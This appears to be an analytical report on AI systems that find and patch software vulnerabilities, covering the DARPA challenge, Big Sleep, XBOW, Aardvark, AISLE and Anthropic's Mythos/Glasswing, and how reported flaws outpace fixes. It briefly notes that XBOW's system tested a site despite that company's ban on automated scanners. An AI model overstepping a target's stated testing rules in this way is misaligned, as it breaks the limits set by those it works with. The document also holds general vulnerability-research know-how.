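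The finalists' accuracy is not directly comparable with the simple agents' results because the finalists chose which patches to submit, and many attempted only flaws they had proved, while the researchers gave the simple agents every flaw and a working proof of each. The finalists correctly patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent could repair. In shadowsocks-libev, some systems recognized the same mistake at several places in one function and repaired them all, including those they had no proof for. The simple agents repaired nine flaws that no finalist did. In one of those nine cases, ATLANTIS spent most of its 30-minute limit per flaw compiling Wireshark.

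Both simple agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so their error rates apply to that generation of models. The gaps in a project's tests remain no matter which model writes the patch.

### What the 45 minutes leaves out

DARPA's announcement does not specify the starting point for the 45-minute average. The average excludes the 20 planted flaws that no system patched correctly. Measurement ended when a system submitted its patch, but on real software several slow steps follow submission.

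The organizers reviewed the patches only after the contest, as Kim and colleagues note, but for software in use, someone has to review a patch before its release. In the test of the two simple agents, the models cost $341 in total, while checking the patches took a person-week for each agent. A 40-hour week spread over about 55 flaws is roughly 45 minutes per flaw, about as long as a contest system took to submit a patch. These reviewers also had the organizers' information about each flaw, which a maintainer facing a new report would not have.

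The real flaws went through a longer process. According to OpenSSF, people verified every flaw before telling the maintainers, and Ada Logics needed several rounds of testing. The organizers' partners then reported each flaw under coordinated disclosure, with proof of the flaw and advice on repairing it. The systems had found these flaws by early July 2025, but Zhang and colleagues still described disclosure as ongoing in 2026.

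A patch must then be released and installed. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, predicts that a flood of patches will strain the systems through which users receive upgrades. The contest could not measure either step because nobody was using the altered programs that the competing systems had to repair.

Writing a patch in 45 minutes may save users little time, because developers' median time to fix bugs that OSS-Fuzz detected was already two days, and installing patches can take much longer.

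### Running the systems outside the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to encourage practical use. Teams could earn it $10,000 at a time by getting their technology into software for critical infrastructure. In *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA podcast about the results, office director Kathleen Fisher said people could simply download the systems and start finding and patching flaws.

That was too optimistic for most of them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven published systems and found them largely unusable outside the original teams more than half a year after the contest. They identified three obstacles:

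- **The cloud had gone.** The teams had built their systems for the contest's installation on Microsoft's cloud, which no longer existed. ATLANTIS needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage.
- **Every team had built its own supporting software.** Each had separately written code to track spending on models and to rebuild and test patched programs. Each team would have to keep updating that code as cloud services and models changed.
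- **The parts did not come apart.** A user who wanted one team's fuzzer and another team's patching agent would have had to rewrite one of them.

Four teams had removed some of these obstacles by releasing a local version of their system or a guide to running it locally. Trail of Bits, for example, published a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built OSS-CRS, a platform that lets different systems run on one machine and exchange results. It accepts any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, which gives it more than 1,000 possible targets. They moved ATLANTIS's three flaw-finding parts to the platform in about eight person-days, mostly by changing how those parts started, built software and passed on results. They left out ATLANTIS's symbolic execution, which had caused trouble on some projects and contributed only 1.7% of the system's results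 in the contest.

They then ran these parts on eight open-source projects, with 16 processor cores, 24 hours and at most $50 of model use for each. The projects ranged from 3,000 lines of code to almost 2 million, and OSS-Fuzz had been testing some of them for years. The run found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. A language model drafted the patches, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand before sending it to the maintainers. At the time of publication, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet replied about the other six.

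After the contest, members of the fourth-placed team used FuzzingBrain on other open-source software and found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, including CUPS, which handles printing on many Linux machines. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 36.

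## Language models find flaws in real software, 2024 to early 2026

The AI Cyber Challenge gave its systems prepared harnesses and had them look for planted flaws. Over the same period and into 2026, several companies ran language models on software already in use, where nobody knew how many flaws there were. The people responsible for that software then had to decide whether each finding was real. Their decisions are better evidence of how well the systems work than the companies' own counts of flaws found.

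### How a language model looks for flaws

A typical system works like the agents in DARPA's final that found flaws by reasoning. It has the source code and a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can safely run the software. It reads some of the code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw, and tests it in the sandbox with an input that should make the software fail. If the software doesn't fail, it revises the hypothesis or the input and tries again.

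A crash in a test version with a sanitizer is good confirmation of a memory error, but other flaws don't cause crashes. Suppose the printer library requires a password to change a device's name, but a newer command for restoring old settings changes it without one. To confirm this flaw, the system needs a rule it can check, such as "nobody without the password can change the name". It runs the restore command in the sandbox without a password and checks whether the name has changed.

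The system then removes duplicates and writes a report with the evidence, the likely cause and often a proposed patch. A person usually checks the report before it goes out.

Fuzzers and language models tend to miss different flaws. Fuzzing runs each test quickly with little compute and works well on code that reads files or messages, but an ordinary fuzzer would not detect a missing password check, because the flaw doesn't cause a crash. A model can read code that no fuzzing harness reaches and identify that one function lacks a check that a similar function has. But it makes far fewer attempts, may miss a flaw on one run that it finds on the next, and can describe convincing flaws that do not exist.

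### Big Sleep and SQLite, 2024

Google's Big Sleep agent had the first well-documented success. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team for finding zero-days, built it with Google DeepMind and tried it on SQLite, a database engine used in phones and in many programs, including browsers. Team Atlanta had found a flaw in SQLite during the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, and the Google team wanted to see whether Big Sleep could find a more serious one.

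The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent a change together with the programmer's description of it. It asked the agent to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed, rather than search all of SQLite for anything suspicious. Security researchers call this narrower search *variant analysis*. A programmer who makes a mistake in one place has often made it elsewhere, and attackers look for these repeated mistakes by hand.

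In the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent first tried to adapt a test that came with the change. The test needed a component missing from its copy of SQLite, so the agent looked for a built-in substitute and wrote a new test around it. The new test crashed the program, though through a slightly different bug than the one the agent was looking for. The agent's explanations had been vague before the crash, but afterward it identified the cause correctly.

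SQLite stores a table column's number in a field where −1 means the row's own identifier. One function did not allow for this value. It subtracted 1, got −2, and used the result as a position in a list that starts at 0. In the test version, a built-in check then stopped the program. The released version would have had no such check, and the function would have overwritten neighboring memory, probably in a way an attacker could exploit.

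Google reported the flaw to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day. No official release had included the flaw, so no users were exposed. This is the ideal outcome for a defender, because users don't have to install a patch. However, it was a single success, and Google Project Zero did not report how many runs found nothing.

Fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because of its setup. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the component that contained the faulty function, and another harness used an older copy without the mistake. The Google team then fuzzed the right version for 150 processor-hours, starting from samples that contained the relevant keywords, and still did not find the flaw. Code coverage was a poor guide here because an input could run the faulty function many times without supplying the one value that triggered the flaw. Even so, the team thought a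 fuzzer built for a particular target would probably find at least as many flaws as Big Sleep.

### The SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use

On July 15, 2025, Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that its AI agent Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to exploit. Google said it had stopped them beforehand, and believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the real world. If so, it is the closest case on record to a machine removing a threat before it harmed anyone.

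In The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw the attackers meant to use. The spokesperson said the analysts passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

The flaw is a counting error. SQLite tracked the columns in certain queries with a number that could grow past 32,767, the largest value that fit in the space where it was stored. At 32,768, the stored number wrapped around to −32,768. The program then used this negative number as a position in a list and wrote outside the memory set aside for the list, according to a Google advisory reproduced in *SQLite*, a post by Coopersmith (2025) to a security mailing list.

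People did more of the work than the announcement suggests. MITRE's official entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to compare two versions of the source code by eye. The agent therefore seems to have searched much less than all of SQLite, much as systems did in the DARPA final's challenges that pointed them to a single change. Its help may still have been decisive, because the analysts believed they had little time.

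SQLite and Google published conflicting dates for the fix. SQLite's list of vulnerabilities dates it to June 27, 2025, and the release containing it to June 28. According to Google's advisory, Google reported the flaw on June 28 and it was fixed on June 30. Google may have told the developers informally before filing a report, or somebody else may have reported the bug first. On either set of dates, the repair was very fast, as SQLite's repairs usually are.

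Accounts also differ on how dangerous the flaw was. Google's executives called it critical, but the company rated it 7.2 out of 10, or "high", in the MITRE entry. SQLite's developers point out that an attacker must first be able to run database commands of their own choosing, which few applications allow outsiders to do. This makes the flaw less useful by itself, but it could still do harm, since serious attacks often combine several flaws and one of the others could provide that access.

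Google has not said who the attackers were or what its analysts saw, so outsiders cannot check whether an attack was imminent. Android complicated the story further on June 1, 2026, when it published a fix for a flaw with a different number, CVE-2025-48595. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026) warned that attackers might already be using it against selected targets, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day.

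This may be the same flaw. OSV's *ASB-A-430889718* (2026), a database entry for the Android fix, shows that the fix changed Android's copy of SQLite, including the function that Big Sleep had helped to identify. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), by an independent Android developer, calls the two flaws identical twins. But the Android fix included several SQLite repairs. One was for a separate counting error, in a function that joins pieces of text, that SQLite's developers had fixed in February 2025. The attackers could have been using that error instead.

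If it was the same flaw, the timing of the attacks matters, but nobody has published it. If the attacks came before June 27, 2025, Google had not stopped the flaw's first use. If they came after, SQLite's developers had fixed their code in time, but the fix had not reached the phones. Android's warning might also refer only to the preparations that Google's analysts saw in 2025.

The delay on phones is much better documented. Divested counts 339 days from SQLite's fix to Android's public fix. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, objects to June 2026 press reports that called the flaw a zero-day. Phone makers had received the fix privately in late September 2025 and could have shipped it immediately, as GrapheneOS did. Siemens lists two of its industrial products as affected by the original SQLite flaw.

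Google can fairly claim that AI helped fix a flaw that attackers apparently already knew about. Only Google's own statement supports the claim that the fix came before the first attack. Even if it did, the attackers still had a possible way into unpatched phones for most of a year.

### XBOW enters the bug bounties

Big Sleep worked from source code, whereas XBOW, a security company, tested its system on live websites without access to their code. It did this through HackerOne, a marketplace where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. By mid-2025 the system had reached first place on HackerOne's US ranking, ahead of thousands of people.

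XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the method. Language models, with some human help, read each company's rules to work out which sites the system could test. This sometimes failed, and one company removed XBOW for breaking its ban on automatic scanners. The system grouped near-identical sites by comparing their text and screenshots, so that it did not test the same software repeatedly. A separate program called a *validator* checked each suspected flaw. For example, if the system reported that an attacker could run a script in a visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in a real browser and checked whether the script ran.

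Most validators were ordinary programs, although XBOW says some used a language model. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW said there were "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW's staff also reviewed every report before submission, because HackerOne requires this for automated tools.

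XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published what had happened to them:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Company fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Company accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative", meaning that the company saw nothing it needed to fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

XBOW's own figures contradict its claim that the companies confirmed every submission. The companies accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports that had a decision. Another 23% were duplicates, most of them presumably real flaws that somebody had reported first. The companies or XBOW dismissed the remaining 28%, though some of these described real problems that a company's rules excluded.

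That is a respectable record for a machine working without source code, and the judges had no reason to favor it. However, only 130 of the 433 accepted flaws had been fixed. XBOW explains that most of the others were reported to programs that acknowledged the problem but took no further action. Websites are also relatively easy to fix, since the owner can correct one copy and protect every visitor. The flaw XBOW found in GlobalProtect, a product from the security company Palo Alto Networks for connecting to office networks, was harder to deal with because it affected more than 2,000 separate machines.

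### Aardvark checks every change

In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, a system designed to work continuously alongside a software team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the system first reads the whole project and writes a *threat model*, a description of what the software has to protect and from whom. When a team first connects a project, Aardvark checks the project's history against that description, and it then checks each new change the same way. It tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex drafts a patch for a person to review. Aardvark does not use fuzzing.

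Catching a flaw as it is added lets developers fix it before release, as they did with Big Sleep's first success. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2% of code changes introduce a bug.

In OpenAI's own tests, Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately inserted flaws in a set of projects. This figure does not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every line of code would score 100%. In October 2025, the outside evidence was limited to ten flaws in open-source software that had received CVE numbers.

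By March 2026 OpenAI had renamed the system Codex Security and opened it to more customers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in 30 days it scanned more than 1.2 million changes and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI emphasized that critical findings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of changes, so reviewers would not have to read too much. But critical and high-severity findings together amounted to almost 1% of changes, close to OpenAI's earlier estimate for bugs of every kind. The system may have found many older flaws or rated flaws as more severe than they were.

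SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that OpenAI's scans of open-source software had led to 14 CVE numbers, and that false positives had fallen by more than half during testing. A fall by half could mean from 10% to 5% or from 80% to 40%, which would still leave many false alarms. The 14 CVE numbers are also not a fair measure of how many of the 11,353 findings are real, because companies rarely request CVE numbers for flaws in their private code.

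### AISLE and OpenSSL

OpenSSL is the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw. Since Heartbleed was disclosed, experts have repeatedly audited the library and OSS-Fuzz has continuously tested it, so new flaws there are harder to find than in a neglected project. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities and credited researchers at AISLE, a security start-up, with reporting all of them. AISLE said its AI system had found them.

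The maintainers rated one of the 12 flaws high-severity, one moderate and the other ten low. The most serious was a buffer overflow in code that reads encrypted messages, the same general kind of mistake as in the printer library. Some of the faulty code was more than 25 years old. AISLE also said its system proposed the patches that the maintainers adopted for five of the flaws.

This is unusually strong confirmation, because the maintainers judged each flaw, graded it and released a fix before the announcement. It is weaker evidence about the system itself, since AISLE revealed little about how it worked, how much its researchers contributed, or how many suspected flaws they discarded before reporting these.

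### Five hundred flaws from Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The researchers gave the model a virtual machine containing the code and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them. They focused on memory errors because crashes make them easy to confirm. Claude then removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's security staff checked the first findings and wrote patches by hand, and the company hired outside researchers to help as the number of findings grew.

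A flaw in CGIF, a library for making GIF images, shows why a model can succeed where fuzzing fails. CGIF compresses each picture, and its code was written on the assumption that the result would never be larger than the original, which is nearly always true. But the compression method builds a table of repeated patterns, and an unusual sequence of data can make the output larger than the original and overflow its buffer. Claude recognized this from how the method works. A fuzzer can run every line of the library without producing such a sequence.

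The 500 flaws had been confirmed, mostly by Anthropic and people it paid. When Anthropic announced them, it was still reporting them to maintainers, and only the first patches had appeared. It did not publish how many candidates it had rejected or how many flaws had been fixed.

Anthropic's work on Firefox, which began with the crash described earlier, produced 112 reports to Mozilla. Mozilla recognized 22 vulnerabilities among them, rated 14 of those high-severity, and fixed most of the 22 in the next version of the browser. Many of the other reports described bugs that were worth fixing but didn't affect security.

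### Finding and fixing in March 2026

The published counts at the time become sparser from discovery to repair:

| System | Reported findings | Accepted by the software's owners or maintainers | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, two SQLite cases | 2 | 2 | 2 in SQLite itself |
| XBOW | about 1,060 | 433, plus 208 duplicates | 130 |
| Aardvark / Codex Security | 11,353 critical or high-severity | 14 with CVE numbers; no full count | No total published |
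| AISLE, January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | more than 500, after Anthropic's checks | No total published | First patches only |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Firefox | 112 | 22 as vulnerabilities | Most of the 22 |

Repairs kept pace with discoveries where capable teams received a manageable number of good reports, such as at SQLite, OpenSSL and Mozilla. For the larger totals of flaws, repairs had fallen behind or nobody had published the figures. OpenAI expected tools like Aardvark to find more and more bugs, and adopted a disclosure policy without rigid deadlines to avoid pressuring developers. Anthropic warned in February that the customary 90-day disclosure period might not remain workable given the speed and volume of AI discoveries. Maintainers also had to deal with reports that the senders had not checked, and in January the curl project ended its bug bounty largely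 because of them.

Many of the companies building these systems still thought defenders were ahead. Joyce argued in 2025 that AI favors defenders because they own and control the systems they protect. That is true of Google's own services, but SQLite's developers do not control the phones that contain their code.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which it took as a reason for optimism. Researchers had asked the model to write working exploits for the flaws it had found in Firefox. After several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it had succeeded with only two, both in a test version that lacked some of the browser's protections. Anthropic did not expect this gap to last long and urged developers to use the time to secure their software. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at writing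 exploits.

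## Claude Mythos and the growing backlog of unfixed flaws, April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it for general use. Its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that similar abilities would soon spread to people who might misuse them. Anthropic wanted the organizations behind important software to search that software for flaws first. Through the Project Glasswing program, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations. It also committed up to $100 million of free use.

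Anthropic gave three examples of what the model had found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without triggering the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement.

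### Wider access with limits

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor, to approved users. It also released a version for everyone, Claude Fable 5, which blocked security work useful for both attack and defense.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another way to limit misuse, which is to give people the model's results without letting them prompt it. A customer of Claude Security, the company's scanning product, selects some of its own code, and Mythos 5 returns a list of suspected flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer cannot request an exploit, and a person has to approve every patch. This lowers the risk, but a customer whose code includes a copy of an open-source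 library could still learn of a flaw that probably exists in everyone else's copy too.

In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals and moved Glasswing members to the one with the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of the other two levels on 50 simulated attack tasks, using a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. The level for purely defensive work blocked 46 of the tasks. The level for authorized attack testing blocked none, and the model completed 34 of them, the same number as without safeguards.

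### How large was the jump?

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and considered exploiting flaws separately from finding them.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in a browser component and measures how far the model gets through 16 stages, ending with running code of its own choosing. Epoch AI compared each model's overall score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

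Some people had considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal because, according to Epoch AI, several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on some older benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and also found a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

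If progress had stayed on trend, the best models would have reached this level around November 2026, with Epoch AI's interval running from July 2026 to May 2027. That gap is a rough measure of the head start Glasswing gave defenders.

The evidence that Mythos is better than older models at finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted 142% more high-severity and critical CVEs from 21 notable organizations in April than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But these organizations had also begun to search much harder, partly using credits from Anthropic. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark hard enough to settle the question.

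The curl project had already searched its code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability there, of low severity. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. Both are still useful because people have to check the findings.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software itself. Anthropic publishes the results on a dashboard, which showed these totals on November 2, 2026:

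| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw that has not yet been confirmed. Six outside firms try to reproduce each candidate they receive, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By November 2 there were up to 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews, so the firms had reviewed about one candidate in six.

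The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed findings valid, but a valid finding may already be known or may never be fixed. If they confirmed the missing length check in the printer library, for example, it would count as valid even if somebody else had reported it a month earlier, or if the volunteer declined to fix it because the library was meant only for trusted networks. The firms can also make mistakes. Anthropic calls the rate just one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to reflect progress.

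The 94.2% rate also cannot be applied to the other candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so those the firms have reviewed are not a random sample. Nor does the rate cover the 3,225 findings (63% of all reports) that Anthropic sent directly, some of them because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Anthropic warns that the direct reports may include false positives, so some of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it says it has disclosed may not be real.

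Severity ratings depend on who assigns them. In Anthropic's records, the outside firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings they had assessed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high-severity or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software and may apply their own rating rules, but they may also underrate flaws in their own work.

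The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had been reported to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or already fixed, and Anthropic says others were unreported for lack of capacity. The maintainer cannot begin to repair a confirmed flaw while it waits to be reported.

### Twenty-one reports and three patches a day

The first version of the dashboard, from May 22, allows a comparison over 164 days:

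| | May 22 | November 2 | Change | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 | 21.3 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +532 | 3.2 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 | 18.0 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. At 3.2 patches a day, clearing the backlog of 4,458 reports would take almost four years, even if Anthropic sent no more.

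Some backlog is unavoidable because a patch takes time to write. If reports arrive at a steady rate, then:

open reports = reports per day × average days to fix

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report, says high-severity and critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If maintainers fixed every report that quickly, 21.3 reports a day would leave only about 300 open at a time. Even a 90-day average would leave about 1,900. The two-week figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases.

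However, the reports arrived unevenly. In early September, Anthropic's public record of individual findings listed about 2,300 as reported, and on November 2 it listed about 5,080. Some of that increase may be late record-keeping, but more than half of the reports could have been less than ten weeks old by then.

The 1,596 reports from before May 22 are a better test, since all of them were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for these older reports, 967 would still have had no known patch. The true number was probably higher, because some patches must have been for newer reports. But Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without a full check, so some may have been false or duplicates.

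Anthropic also misses some repairs, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. The company then relies on Claude to detect the change in the code. Both problems make the backlog look larger than it is. But Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals, and the May total might still have included some, so genuine reports could have grown by more than 21 a day.

These explanations do not account for the whole backlog. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already strained system, and several maintainers had asked it to slow down. In November, the company confirmed that serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were past their deadline and still unpublished, though it did not say how many.

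The figures show that finding flaws was no longer the slowest step for the open-source software Anthropic searched. They cannot show how much danger users were in, because that also depended on what attackers knew and whether users had installed the fixes.

### Companies that fix their own code

The results differ greatly where an organization owns the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, it had confirmed 22 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's staff may also have searched harder the second time, which could explain part of the twelvefold increase. They kept up with it because they could check, write and release the repairs themselves.

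Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Its team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic reports how many bugs Cloudflare found but not how many it fixed.

Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. It attributes the contrast with open source largely to ownership, since an enterprise fixes its own code, while an open-source repair usually needs a volunteer and a private disclosure process. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the enterprise figure combines an unstated number of companies and may include easier flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security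 Issues* (2026) reports the company's total for its own systems, although an "issue" there need not be a software flaw.

The largest count comes from the Glasswing partners, who found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to an October announcement by Anthropic reported in The Hacker News. Another 5,500 were found through open-source scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated high or critical. The article doesn't give the number the partners fixed, so the 129,000 figure can't be used to judge whether repairs kept pace.

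Outsiders also cannot check that figure. It comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The five-times estimate depends on what the other partners found, and the most active users may have been the most likely to answer the survey.

For comparison, organizations around the world published 93,450 CVEs for all software in 2026 up to early November. Even if all of these had come from the partners, more than a quarter of the partners' 129,000 flaws would have had no CVE number of their own. This could be because companies often fix their online services and internal programs without publishing anything. Some of the flaws may also have been too minor for anyone to request a CVE.

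### VulnCheck's criticism

The most detailed criticism of Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) accepts that AI is effective at finding flaws but argues that the results fall far short of Anthropic's claims:

- **Few fixes.** Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report, marked only 217 as fixed. Between September 8 and November 2, the company added 11,813 candidates to its total, while the number of findings marked fixed rose by 15.
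- **Many discarded entries.** The ledger contained 7,349 entries. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Garrity doubts that 94.2% of findings can be valid when the discarded entries far outnumber the fixes.
- **Little effect on the public record.** Garrity found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.
- **Little use to attackers.** VulnCheck knew of attacks that used only two of the 442. One flaw was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other in a file-sharing program called Rejetto HTTP File Server.
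- **More work for maintainers.** Anthropic had begun offering projects scans whose results the maintainers check themselves, and curl had rejected more than half of the findings it had assessed.

Anthropic marks a finding in its ledger as a duplicate if it turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If it repeats an issue already known to others, Anthropic marks it as withdrawn instead. Garrity argues that the 1,654 duplicates show other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but under these definitions they are not evidence of that.

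The duplicates may still have wasted maintainers' time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified findings directly. The November total, which no longer included duplicates and some withdrawn findings, was 3,225. The drop is close to the number of duplicates, which suggests most of these had already reached maintainers.

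Garrity's September article has better evidence of rediscovery. For 18 findings in the ledger, a patch had appeared before Anthropic reported the flaw. The number is small, but only a minority of the findings were public by September.

The duplicates do not disprove the 94.2% rate either. If Claude finds the same real bug twice, the outside firms can correctly judge both findings valid. Garrity's objection is more persuasive as a warning that the rate does not measure how many findings are new and useful.

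The low number of known attacks is hard to interpret. Attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws. The number could also be low because maintainers patched flaws before attackers noticed them, which would be a success for defenders, or because Claude mostly found flaws that no attacker would have wanted. The 442 CVEs also leave out nearly all of the flaws not yet patched or published, and VulnCheck can count only detected attacks.

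### Why 217, 442 and 629 differ

The three figures most often quoted for Glasswing's results count different things:

| Figure | Counted by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | VulnCheck, from Anthropic's ledger | Individual entries marked fixed |
| 442 | VulnCheck, from many public records | CVE numbers credited to Anthropic |
| 629 | Anthropic's dashboard | Reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a later patch |

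The 442 and the 629 are counts of different things, and the first is not a subset of the second. VulnCheck gathers CVEs from security advisories and changes to the Linux kernel as well as from the ledger, so its count can include work that isn't on the dashboard. One flaw can have two CVE numbers, and many patched flaws have none. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and a single flaw may have both.

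The gap between 217 and 629 is more puzzling because both figures come from Anthropic. Secrecy explains part of it. The ledger does not name the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends, and in November Anthropic still waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The dashboard can therefore count a recent patch before the ledger shows the flaw as fixed.

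That delay cannot explain the whole gap. In early September, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November 2, all 421 patches were more than 45 days old, but only 217 findings were marked as fixed in the ledger. Anthropic probably does not update every entry when a patch appears. Garrity noted that the company updated the ledger rarely and in large batches, and suspected nobody reviewed it carefully. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault's article appeared.

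The dashboard is the better guide to the pace of repair. Its total rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15, so repairs had not stalled, contrary to VulnCheck's suggestion. VulnCheck's own list of CVEs also grew, from about 300 in late September to 442 in early November. That is a little over three a day, about the same as the dashboard's rate for patches. But three patches a day is still slow compared with 21 reports a day, so the criticism holds on this point even with Anthropic's higher figure.

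The German journalist Cornelißen (2026) compared the two companies' figures in *Glasswing* and likewise concluded that some of VulnCheck's criticism is sound and some rests on a misreading. The article adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Judging all of Glasswing by the 217 therefore leaves out most of the program, including the part where repair is probably fastest.

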